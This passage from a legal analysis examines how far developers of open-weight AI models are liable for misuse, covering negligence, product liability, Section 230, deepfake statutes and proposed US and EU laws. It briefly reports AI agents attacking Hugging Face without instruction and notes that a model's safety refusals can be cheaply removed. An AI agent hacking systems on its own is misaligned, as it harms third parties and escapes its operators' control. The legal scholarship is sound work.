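A developer that only reads reports of abuse is in a much safer position. Under *Taamneh* and *Risley*, general knowledge that some users break the law is not enough for aiding and abetting liability, and many reports arrive after the users involved have downloaded the weights. Keeping the file online, or publishing a better version, continues the help but still offers it to everyone on the same terms. The developer is at greater risk if a report identifies a criminal and it then gives that person technical support. Reports of abuse are more useful to a plaintiff suing for negligence, who does not have to prove that the developer knowingly took part in a crime.

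### Laws against tools made mainly for a wrong

Some statutes ban supplying a tool because of its main purpose, so a court need not decide what the supplier knew about any one user. It has long been a federal crime to sell a device knowing that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting conversations. The DMCA bans tools for breaking copy protection if their maker designed them primarily for that purpose, they have little other commercial use, or the seller markets them for it.

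Britain and Germany have similar laws on hacking tools. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. Read literally, this could cover almost any capable model, but under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses. The German offence covers programs whose purpose is to commit such crimes. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2009 that a program merely suitable for hacking does not qualify.

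Two state laws on sexual deepfakes took effect in January 2026. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse images. Publishing weights is plainly distribution, but "sole intent" is a narrow test, and a publisher could try to avoid liability by pointing to some lawful use. California lets the person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly facilitates its creation or recklessly aids and abets it. Recklessness, which means ignoring an obvious risk, is easier to prove than the knowledge that *Taamneh* required. The law also targets companies that provide services to "nudify" apps, whose main purpose is to make such images. It presumes that such a company is liable if the company continues for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the app does.

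A general image model falls outside the Texas law, and California targets suppliers of a different kind of app. A plaintiff in California could still argue that the model's developer was reckless, for instance if testers had warned before release that the model readily undressed real people in photographs. No court appears to have decided whether publishing a general model can be reckless in this sense.

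Specialised derivatives are much more exposed to liability. An add-on that only removes clothing from photographs has almost no other use, and its publisher would struggle to deny the intent that the Texas law requires. An add-on that reproduces an actress's face is less clear, because people can use it for satire or ordinary portraits, but naked pictures of her on its download page would be strong evidence of the publisher's intent. The case against the publisher of an "uncensored" version of a general model is weaker still, because the model has many lawful uses.

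## Negligence: a duty to guard against misuse by others

A developer that publishes a general model knows that some strangers will use it for crime. That knowledge is too vague for aiding and abetting, but it may be enough for negligence, which requires no guilty intent. The victim has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law compensates. The court can ask whether a careful company would have published the model, so negligence is probably a greater threat than secondary liability to an open developer, which does little for its users after release.

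### Duty: stolen anthrax and ordinary goods

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not just to its customers. The company whose network the user broke into never agreed to the open developer's licence, so the licence's disclaimer should not affect its claim.

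Courts hesitate more when the harm came through someone else's crime. The case most favourable to victims arose from the anthrax letters of 2001. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, died after inhaling anthrax from one of the letters. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax came from an army laboratory with poor security, where samples had been going missing since 1992. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unknown criminal.

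In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a majority of the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling dangerous material such as anthrax owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent its theft. Under Florida law, anyone whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must act carefully, and the duty grows with the risk. The law seldom requires a bystander to prevent a crime, but the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax. The majority also approved of an earlier decision about a car rental company whose number plates let robbers pick out tourists. The court did not decide whether the laboratories had been careless, and the government settled with the Stevens family in 2011.

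Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue that a developer must protect dangerous weights against theft. The argument for a duty seems at least as strong when the developer releases the weights publicly, since it would be odd to require a company to protect a file from thieves but allow it to let anyone download it. But the Florida court stressed that anthrax posed an almost unparalleled risk, and most models are much more like ordinary goods than like anthrax.

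Courts are reluctant to hold sellers of ordinary goods liable for what their customers do. A car dealer need not check that a buyer has a driving licence, even though some buyers will obviously drive badly. Judges often settle such cases by ruling that the seller had no duty, so a jury never considers whether the seller was careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for making the model available. He also rejects the view that developers never have a duty to guard against misuse, and expects judges to tailor the duty to the kind of case.

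A developer's duty will therefore probably depend on what its model can do. Releasing a model that helps with general coding is like selling a car, while releasing one that can design a new pathogen without expert help is closer to storing anthrax. A model that can break into company networks falls between these two cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about developers' liability for misuse, as they have about gun makers' liability.

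### Breach: what a careful developer would do

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose, expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Juries usually hear a simpler instruction, to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, but the comparison is similar.

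An open developer can remove dangerous material from its training data, release the model in stages, or keep it on a server. It can also test the model after its refusals have been trained away, since that is the version criminals will use. The burden of keeping a model closed includes the benefits the public would lose. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers, but it also helps people repair their own systems, so Ramakrishnan thinks publishing one could be reasonable, especially once similar models are widespread.

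A company cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors took no more care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat inadequately equipped because it had no working radio receiver, although most tugs also lacked one. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force in this way. If other developers test for hacking ability before release and one does not, the omission will be strong evidence against it.

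However, test results can also be used against the developer. A test report showing that the model can attack networks is evidence of diligence if the developer acted on it, but can support punitive damages if the developer did not. Ramakrishnan worries that this discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders cannot easily find.

### Causation and the intervening criminal

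The victim must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. If the developer skipped a test, for example, the victim has to prove that the test would probably have revealed the danger, and that the developer would then have changed the model or held it back. The developer can also argue that the criminal would have succeeded with another free model.

The criminal's own choice is a further obstacle. Courts once commonly treated a deliberate crime as an intervening cause, which ended the responsibility of anyone who had made it easier. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse the defendant only if the crime was unforeseeable. AI developers have weakened that defence by publishing warnings about misuse. But foreseeability is flexible, and a judge may call a harm unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair.

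### The break-in

The company whose network the user broke into must first show a kind of loss that negligence law covers. If the attack destroyed equipment, the company can claim property damage. If the user copied customer records and the company paid for investigators and lost business, its loss is purely financial, which negligence law rarely covers. Many hacking claims could fail for this reason, whatever the developer did. A hospital patient injured because an attack shut down equipment would not have this problem, since the loss is a physical injury.

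Suppose the company gets past that point. The open developer's testers had reported that the model, without its refusals, could break into ordinary business networks with little guidance, and managers published it the next week to beat a competitor. A judge could well find a duty because the developer knew about a specific and serious danger, and a jury could find the release careless. If the tests had instead shown that the model was no better at hacking than others already available, the same release would look reasonable, and the company would also struggle to prove that publishing the model made any difference.

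A closed developer can take more precautions after release, so it has more chances to be careless. For instance, it might ignore an alarm about a user's account. But it can also produce records of the requests it blocked, while an open developer has no such evidence of what happened on a user's computer.

### The problem of proof

The company may not know that the user had a model, because its records show the intrusion but not the software that wrote the attack code. If the police identify a suspect who used a closed model, the developer's logs may connect his prompts with the attack. If he ran a downloaded model, the only record may be on his machine, and he can erase it.

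Ramakrishnan points out that a victim will find it harder to prove that an attacker used particular open weights than to prove that he used a model through an API. This gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release. He thinks negligence partly corrects this incentive, because a developer that chooses the riskier release without good reason is more likely to lose in court. Strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took every care, does not correct it. His point is sound, but negligence corrects the incentive only when the victim has identified the model. If almost nobody can do that, juries will seldom judge the release.

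Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof. In a 1998 case, a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a doctor prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court held that if a careless act makes a particular harm more likely, and that harm follows, a judge or jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. This rule would help a victim who could not show exactly what a missing safety test would have changed, but not one who could not identify the model involved.

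A closer precedent is the litigation over DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so in 1980 California's highest court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. That approach is harder to apply to open-weight models, which are not interchangeable as the pills were. They differ in ability and in the care their developers took, and nobody knows how many copies of each are in use.

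Plaintiffs are already using closed developers' records against them in court. In February 2026 a former ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account the previous June over descriptions of gun violence, and its staff had discussed telling the police but decided against it, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Victims and relatives are suing OpenAI for negligence and for aiding and abetting. By September OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or others, according to Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026).

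OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge claims. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes OpenAI's argument that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also relies on the logs, which it says show that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If the user had run downloaded weights instead, nobody at the developer would have read her messages or debated calling the police. The families would have had to argue that the release itself was careless, probably without knowing what the model had told her.

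### When product liability reaches free weights

Product liability can let a victim recover without proving carelessness. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Even if other courts follow that ruling, product liability covers only commercial supply, so an open developer's liability may depend on why it gave the weights away.

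Ramakrishnan thinks a release for commercial advantage arguably counts as commercial distribution. For example, a cloud company might publish a free model so that more people rent its computers. The law already treats some free samples and promotional gifts as commercial. A release without a commercial motive almost certainly does not count, so a university that publishes weights for other researchers should be safe from product liability, but not necessarily from negligence. Many companies have both commercial and non-commercial motives, and their internal messages would become important evidence. The EU's new product liability law also distinguishes commercial from non-commercial supply of free software.

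Courts could extend product liability to all free releases. But it applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so Ramakrishnan warns that a hobbyist who put a defective free model into a free app could be liable along with the company that trained it.

The victim must also show that the product was defective, and a criminal's misuse of it does not prove a defect. Under the usual test for design defects, she would point to a safer alternative design. The parties would then argue over whether a closed version of the model counts as one, as they would under Menell and Nimmer's proposal for copyright.

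Makers of non-defective component parts have further protection. In 2012 California's highest court refused to hold manufacturers of pumps and valves for warships liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had supplied. It doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the dangers of every product used with its own. Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. The university may be liable to a misdiagnosed patient, but the original developer should be liable only if it had reason to expect the carelessness. A component maker can lose this protection by taking a substantial part in designing the finished product, so a developer that helps a customer adapt its model takes on more risk than one that only publishes the weights.

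### Whether giving a model away should excuse the developer

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that the public benefit of a free model does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care. Supporters of open release sometimes argue that people who give software away should not be liable for what others do with it. Choi compares this argument to charitable immunity, an old rule that protected charities from lawsuits and that courts have largely abandoned. A hospital that treats a patient for free is still liable for a careless operation.

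*Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) makes a similar argument about donated software by comparing it to donated food and blood. The common law gave donors no special exemption, but legislatures later protected them within limits. A 1996 federal statute, for example, shields good-faith food donors unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. Lawmakers could similarly protect people who publish small free models, while leaving them liable for gross negligence.

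Opponents reply that liability would discourage useful releases. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises reforms that it says would chill open development, and reports that several states have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification by others. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) likewise warns that liability for later harm would probably disproportionately damage open developers. These are good reasons to limit the duty, but they do not show that developers who give a model away should have no duty at all.

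The food analogy is also imperfect because tainted food injures the person who eats it, without anyone intending harm, whereas the break-in required a criminal. The comparison is more convincing when a free model malfunctions and harms its own user.

### Strict liability, negligence or no liability for the model

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks victims should not have to prove that the developer was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, which are so dangerous, even with proper care, that the law makes people pay for any resulting injury. He argues that the worst AI failures may come from behaviour that nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. He also expects victims to struggle to prove that better testing would have prevented the harm.

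Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. A drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take, even if it made the drug perfectly. A developer that argued in its defense that it could not control a dangerous model would risk punitive damages. He relies on courts' willingness to relax the rules of proof, and would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

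Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes the developer pay for all the harm while users and the public keep much of the benefit. Weil would have governments subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not affect decisions about particular requests. A developer that had to pay whenever someone harmed himself with information about medicine doses would make its model refuse to give it, even when most people asking had good reasons.

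They also disagree about disasters too large for a company to pay for. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release improves its chance of owing nothing. Weil's own remedy is punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, so that a company pays for the risk while it is still solvent.

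Courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for open weights on their own. They have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, and hacking ability may soon be too common to count as abnormal. Legislatures could go further. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law limited to catastrophic harm caused by the most advanced developers' systems.

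Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argued in 2024 that only specific applications should give rise to liability, not the underlying models. He compared a model to an electric motor, whose maker cannot know whether it will end up in a blender or a bomb. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to hold that developers should never be liable for misuse.

Ng's argument fits the university that fine-tunes a diagnostic model, because a separate organisation chose the use and could test the model for it. It fits the break-in poorly, because the user downloaded a model that could already find weaknesses and write attack code, and added little except a target. No company built an application in between, so under Ng's rule the victim could sue only the criminal.

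### How the rules change a release decision

Suppose publishing a model is worth $5 million to its developer and $100 million to the public, but adds $20 million of expected harm to strangers. Assume that the victims can prove their cases and that the law covers all their losses. Publishing is good for society overall, because the total benefit of $105 million exceeds the expected harm.

Strict liability still stops the release, because the developer expects to pay $20 million and receive only $5 million. Under negligence, a court that weighed the figures correctly would find the release reasonable. The developer would owe nothing, so it would publish. Negligence may also stop the release if the developer fears that a jury will wrongly find it unreasonable, or if legal fees alone would exceed $5 million.

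If the public benefit is instead $10 million, total benefits are $15 million, less than the harm, so publishing is careless and the developer must pay under either rule.

| Public benefit | Share of harm victims can prove | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | All | Developer expects to pay $20 million and does not publish | Developer owes nothing and publishes |
| $10 million | All | Developer expects to pay $20 million and does not publish | Developer expects to pay $20 million and does not publish |
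| $10 million | One-fifth | Developer expects to pay $4 million and publishes | Developer expects to pay $4 million and publishes |

In the last row the developer publishes a model that does more harm than good, because four-fifths of the harm never leads to a successful claim. The problem of proof can therefore matter more than the choice between the two standards.

Whether publishing is careless also depends on the alternative. With the original figures, suppose the developer could earn the same $5 million from a closed version that gave the public $90 million of benefit and caused $4 million of harm. Compared with that version, publishing the weights would add $10 million of public benefit and $16 million of harm. A jury that made this comparison could find the open release careless, even though it was far better than no release.

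### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services and their users from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided, but it does not protect those who helped create that information. A closed developer will have trouble using it, because its own model generated the output at issue. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the section. An open developer seems no better protected, because the claim against it is that it published its own weights.

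Hosts have a much stronger defence. If a victim sues a site for negligently storing weights that someone else uploaded, the claim comes close to treating the site as a publisher, and some courts have applied section 230 to app stores. Someone who re-uploads another developer's model unchanged might also be protected as a user of the site. A fine-tuner probably would not be protected for the parts it changed. Section 230 does not affect intellectual property claims, so hosts still need the DMCA safe harbour for copyright.

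The First Amendment can also limit private lawsuits, because a court uses government power against speech when it awards damages for it. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI output because Americans have a right to receive information and because a company makes expressive choices when it trains a model. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison's *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) argues that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a similar dispute over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

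Publishing weights raises a separate First Amendment question, because the developer is distributing a file rather than an answer. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) distinguishes source code, which programmers read and use to exchange ideas, from weights, which work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that courts should apply the most demanding constitutional test when governments regulate language models.

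Older cases about books suggest how a court might apply these ideas to negligence. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, but suggested that software might be a product if it failed to work as designed. In 1997 another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Free speech is therefore a more useful defence against negligence claims, which don't require intent, than against claims of aiding and abetting.

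The open developer's free-speech defence would be stronger if its model had only explained hacking to the user. In the break-in, however, the model found the weak points in the company's network and wrote the code that attacked it. A court could reasonably treat that as the work of a tool, in line with the distinction the mushroom decision drew between software and books.

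## Statutes that impose, limit or lift liability

Legislatures can settle questions that courts have left open, such as whether a free model is a product and whether its developer is liable to the victims of people who use it to commit crimes. By December 2026 American lawmakers had proposed many laws on these questions but enacted few. The European Union has gone further by adopting a product liability law that covers software and applies from 9 December 2026.

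### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from biological weapons or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Only the state, not the victims, could have sued over such harm.

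SB 1047 made no exception for open weights. It also kept the original developer responsible for altered copies, unless the person altering the model used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Few fine-tuners would have come close to those thresholds. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200, and the bill would have required a developer to plan for copies like that one.

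Nobel and colleagues argue that open models of this size could not have complied with the bill, because a developer cannot patch published copies or prevent their misuse. That criticism fits the early drafts better than the final text, which required developers to be able to shut down a model only on computers they controlled. An open developer would still have needed to take reasonable care before release, for example by testing the model with its refusals removed. If the model was dangerous enough, reasonable care could have meant not publishing the weights.

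The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Meta and Andrew Ng opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and said that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

California instead passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois now have similar laws. According to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), all three states require reports only for extreme events, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The running example's break-in would fall far below that threshold.

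### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about their systems. It would also impose strict liability for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it in a foreseeable way. A plaintiff who challenges a system's design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk.

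The bill probably applies to weights released for free. It assesses defects at the time of "sale or distribution", and a developer that publishes weights distributes them whether or not anyone pays. That would remove much of the protection open developers may now have because product liability depends on commercial supply. The bill would also invalidate contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which would weaken the disclaimers in standard open-source licences.

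Anyone who substantially modifies a system would also count as a developer. The original developer would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by the modification, which is hard to show. For example, if a fine-tuner removes a model's refusals and a criminal then uses the model to attack a network, the attack depends on both the fine-tuner's change and the hacking ability the original developer trained.

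Other provisions would affect open models in less obvious ways:

- A business that uses a model would answer for its developer if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the reach of US courts. An American company that builds a product on DeepSeek's R1 might therefore pay for a defect in R1.
- Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States before making a system available there. DeepSeek could do this easily, but a hobbyist abroad who uploads an altered model probably would not know of the rule.
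- The law would apply to every lawsuit filed after its enactment, even over older models. A closed developer could withdraw an unsafe model in time, but an open developer could not recall its weights.

In a Senate Judiciary Committee statement, Hawley compared AI to a toy car, noting that parents can sue the maker if the car breaks and injures their child. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* also supports the bill. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, pointed out that lawsuits over teenagers' suicides could soon clarify whether AI companies have a duty of care, which would weaken the case for a new statute. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

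### The Senate proposals after the agent attacks

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not look to the present law for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagreed, arguing that after several such incidents a company can hardly claim not to know what its agents may do.

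Hawley chaired a hearing on the attacks on 30 September 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties are seeking to hold the makers and users of advanced models liable for their misuse. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, summarises its two standards. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, what their system could do and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Both would face civil and criminal liability, and state attorneys general could prosecute them alongside the federal government, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI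 Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

Reports differ on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but LaCasse still described it as a plan a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The bill has not become law.

The bill's effect on open-weight models would depend on how it defines an agent's developer. Weights cannot browse the internet or run commands until someone connects them to software that can, so a company that publishes only weights could argue that the developer is the person who built the agent. If the definition included the company, it would have difficulty meeting the "reasonable safeguards" standard, because downloaders can remove most safeguards. A prosecutor might argue that the only reasonable safeguard was to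 keep the weights private. Someone who fine-tunes a model for hacking and packages it as an agent would more clearly be a developer.

These details would not help the user who broke into the company's network, because he intended the attack and has already committed a crime. The new standard for operators matters more for someone who gives a downloaded agent a lawful task and carelessly lets it act on other people's computers.

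Most Republicans at the hearing were more cautious. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The day before, President Trump had announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, which he called "morally binding". OpenAI said it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation to raise safety standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, went further than Hawley. LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from AI-related cyberattacks, as well as a new right for consumers to sue developers.

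A week later Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That would help victims who never used the model themselves, such as the company and the woman in the running example.

### The gun-maker shield

Congress has protected an industry from liability for its customers' crimes before. After a wave of lawsuits by American cities, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 barred most claims against licensed gun makers and dealers over the criminal misuse of their guns. The act has several exceptions, and three of them matter most here:

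- A dealer is liable for supplying a gun to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously.
- A maker or dealer is liable if it knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation causes the harm.
- A maker is liable for injuries from a defective gun, but not if someone committed a crime by deliberately firing it.

Mexico relied on the exception for violations of law and lost in the Supreme Court, but in 2019 Connecticut's highest court applied it to let families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue the gun maker Remington over its rifle marketing, under a state law on unfair trade practices. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. New York passed a law in 2021 specifically to fit the exception, so a federal shield of this type leaves states some room to restore liability.

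An equivalent shield for AI would end most negligence claims over a release. The company whose network the user broke into could no longer argue that a careful developer would have kept the weights private. It would have to show that the developer knowingly broke a statute on distributing AI, and few such statutes exist. The woman in the deepfake might have more success, because Texas and California already have laws on supplying deepfake tools. The gun shield protects only federally licensed businesses, which must check buyers and keep records. Nobody needs a licence to publish weights, so Congress would be protecting developers who have no such duties.

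### Shields for AI developers

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would shield some AI developers from liability for large-scale disasters, in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* quotes the central clause, under which a developer is not liable for critical harms that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause". These harms include events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people and property damage of $1 billion or more. The shield would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing.

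A developer could qualify by publishing safety and transparency reports, as Tolomia (2026) explains in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. It could also qualify by following recognised codes of practice or agreeing to let a federal agency study the model. An open developer could do all of this as easily as a closed one, and the clause does not distinguish between them. But the size threshold would exclude most universities and hobbyists, so people harmed by an altered open model might be able to sue only a fine-tuner who cannot pay.

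The shield would also produce odd results. If the user's break-in cost one company $2 million, the company could still sue the developer for negligence, but if the same model helped him shut down hospitals and 100 patients died, their families would have to prove recklessness. A developer that released the model despite its own testers' warnings might still be reckless, but one that never ran the tests would be harder to hold liable.

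OpenAI supported SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a *Wired* report that this seemed to be a change of strategy, because the company had until then mostly opposed bills that would have made developers liable. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for serious harm to children. Experts told *Fortune* (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The law Illinois has since adopted requires incident reports, so the state seems to have preferred disclosure to a liability shield.

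Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025 but not passed by Congress, is narrower. It would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers rely on their systems and make mistakes with clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish a description of the model and its known failures and keep it up to date. NBC News reports that the bill would not protect reckless or wilful misconduct. An open developer could meet these conditions without controlling anyone's copy of the model. The university that fine-tunes a diagnostic model would benefit most, while claims over the user's break-in or his deepfake would not be affected.

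In March 2026 the White House proposed a much broader limit, recommending that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for unlawful acts that other people commit with their models. The wording does not settle whether damages count as a penalty. A victim could also argue that a negligence claim penalises the developer for its own carelessness, not for the user's unlawful act. If Congress wrote the statute to rule out that argument, developers of open-weight models would gain the most, since nearly all the harm from published weights comes through someone else's act.

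In September, senators were negotiating a different bargain that would override state AI laws but impose a federal duty of care, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A power to block releases threatens open weights more than a lawsuit does, because it applies before anyone is harmed.

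### The European exemption for free software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, however the maker supplies it. Claimants need not prove carelessness, only that a defect caused their damage. Each member state must write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Models placed on the market before then remain under the older rules, which is more lenient than the AI LEAD Act's approach.

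The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads an altered model to Hugging Face, or a university that publishes weights for other researchers, should therefore not be liable under it. Releasing a model free of charge or under an open licence is not enough by itself to qualify for the exclusion. A free supply can still be commercial under the directive, which gives the example of software supplied in exchange for personal data.

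The directive is difficult to apply to companies that publish weights to promote their other services. A national court would have to decide whether a cloud provider's free model is part of its business, which it plausibly is. Meta faces a further problem because the directive describes free and open-source software as software that users can freely use, modify and redistribute, and Llama's licence restricts all three.

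A business that builds a free model into a product is liable for harm caused by the model's defects. If a company puts the university's diagnostic model into a paid app and the model misdiagnoses a patient, the patient can claim compensation from the company, even though the defect is in the university's work. The university does not have to contribute, because it never placed a product on the market. The company therefore has good reason to test the model before using it, or to buy one from a supplier that will share the cost of compensation.

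Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. The original manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. For open weights, the parties would argue over what the defect was. The manufacturer would blame whoever removed the model's refusals, and the victim would reply that the model was defective from the start because its refusals were so easy to remove.

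The directive gives little help to victims of crimes committed with a model. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. The European Commission also proposed rules to help victims sue over AI when someone was at fault, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### Duties on people who modify models

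Several of these laws would move responsibility to whoever changes a model. This is attractive because a fine-tuner knows what it changed, while the original developer may be unaware of the change. Such laws have to define how much change is enough to move responsibility.

SB 1047 set thresholds based on money and computing power. The European Commission takes a similar approach in its 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, which regulates AI providers. The guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Such thresholds are easy to apply but are a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, while a harmless change such as teaching it a new language may take a great deal.

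A test based on what the modification does would be more accurate but harder to apply. People often combine several altered models, and a court might not be able to tell which change made an attack possible. Hobbyists cannot afford the tests that a large developer runs, and many publish under false names. The worst offenders may publish nothing, since someone who alters a model to commit his own crimes is the user. Duties on modifiers therefore work best against businesses, because they can be identified and have money and customers.

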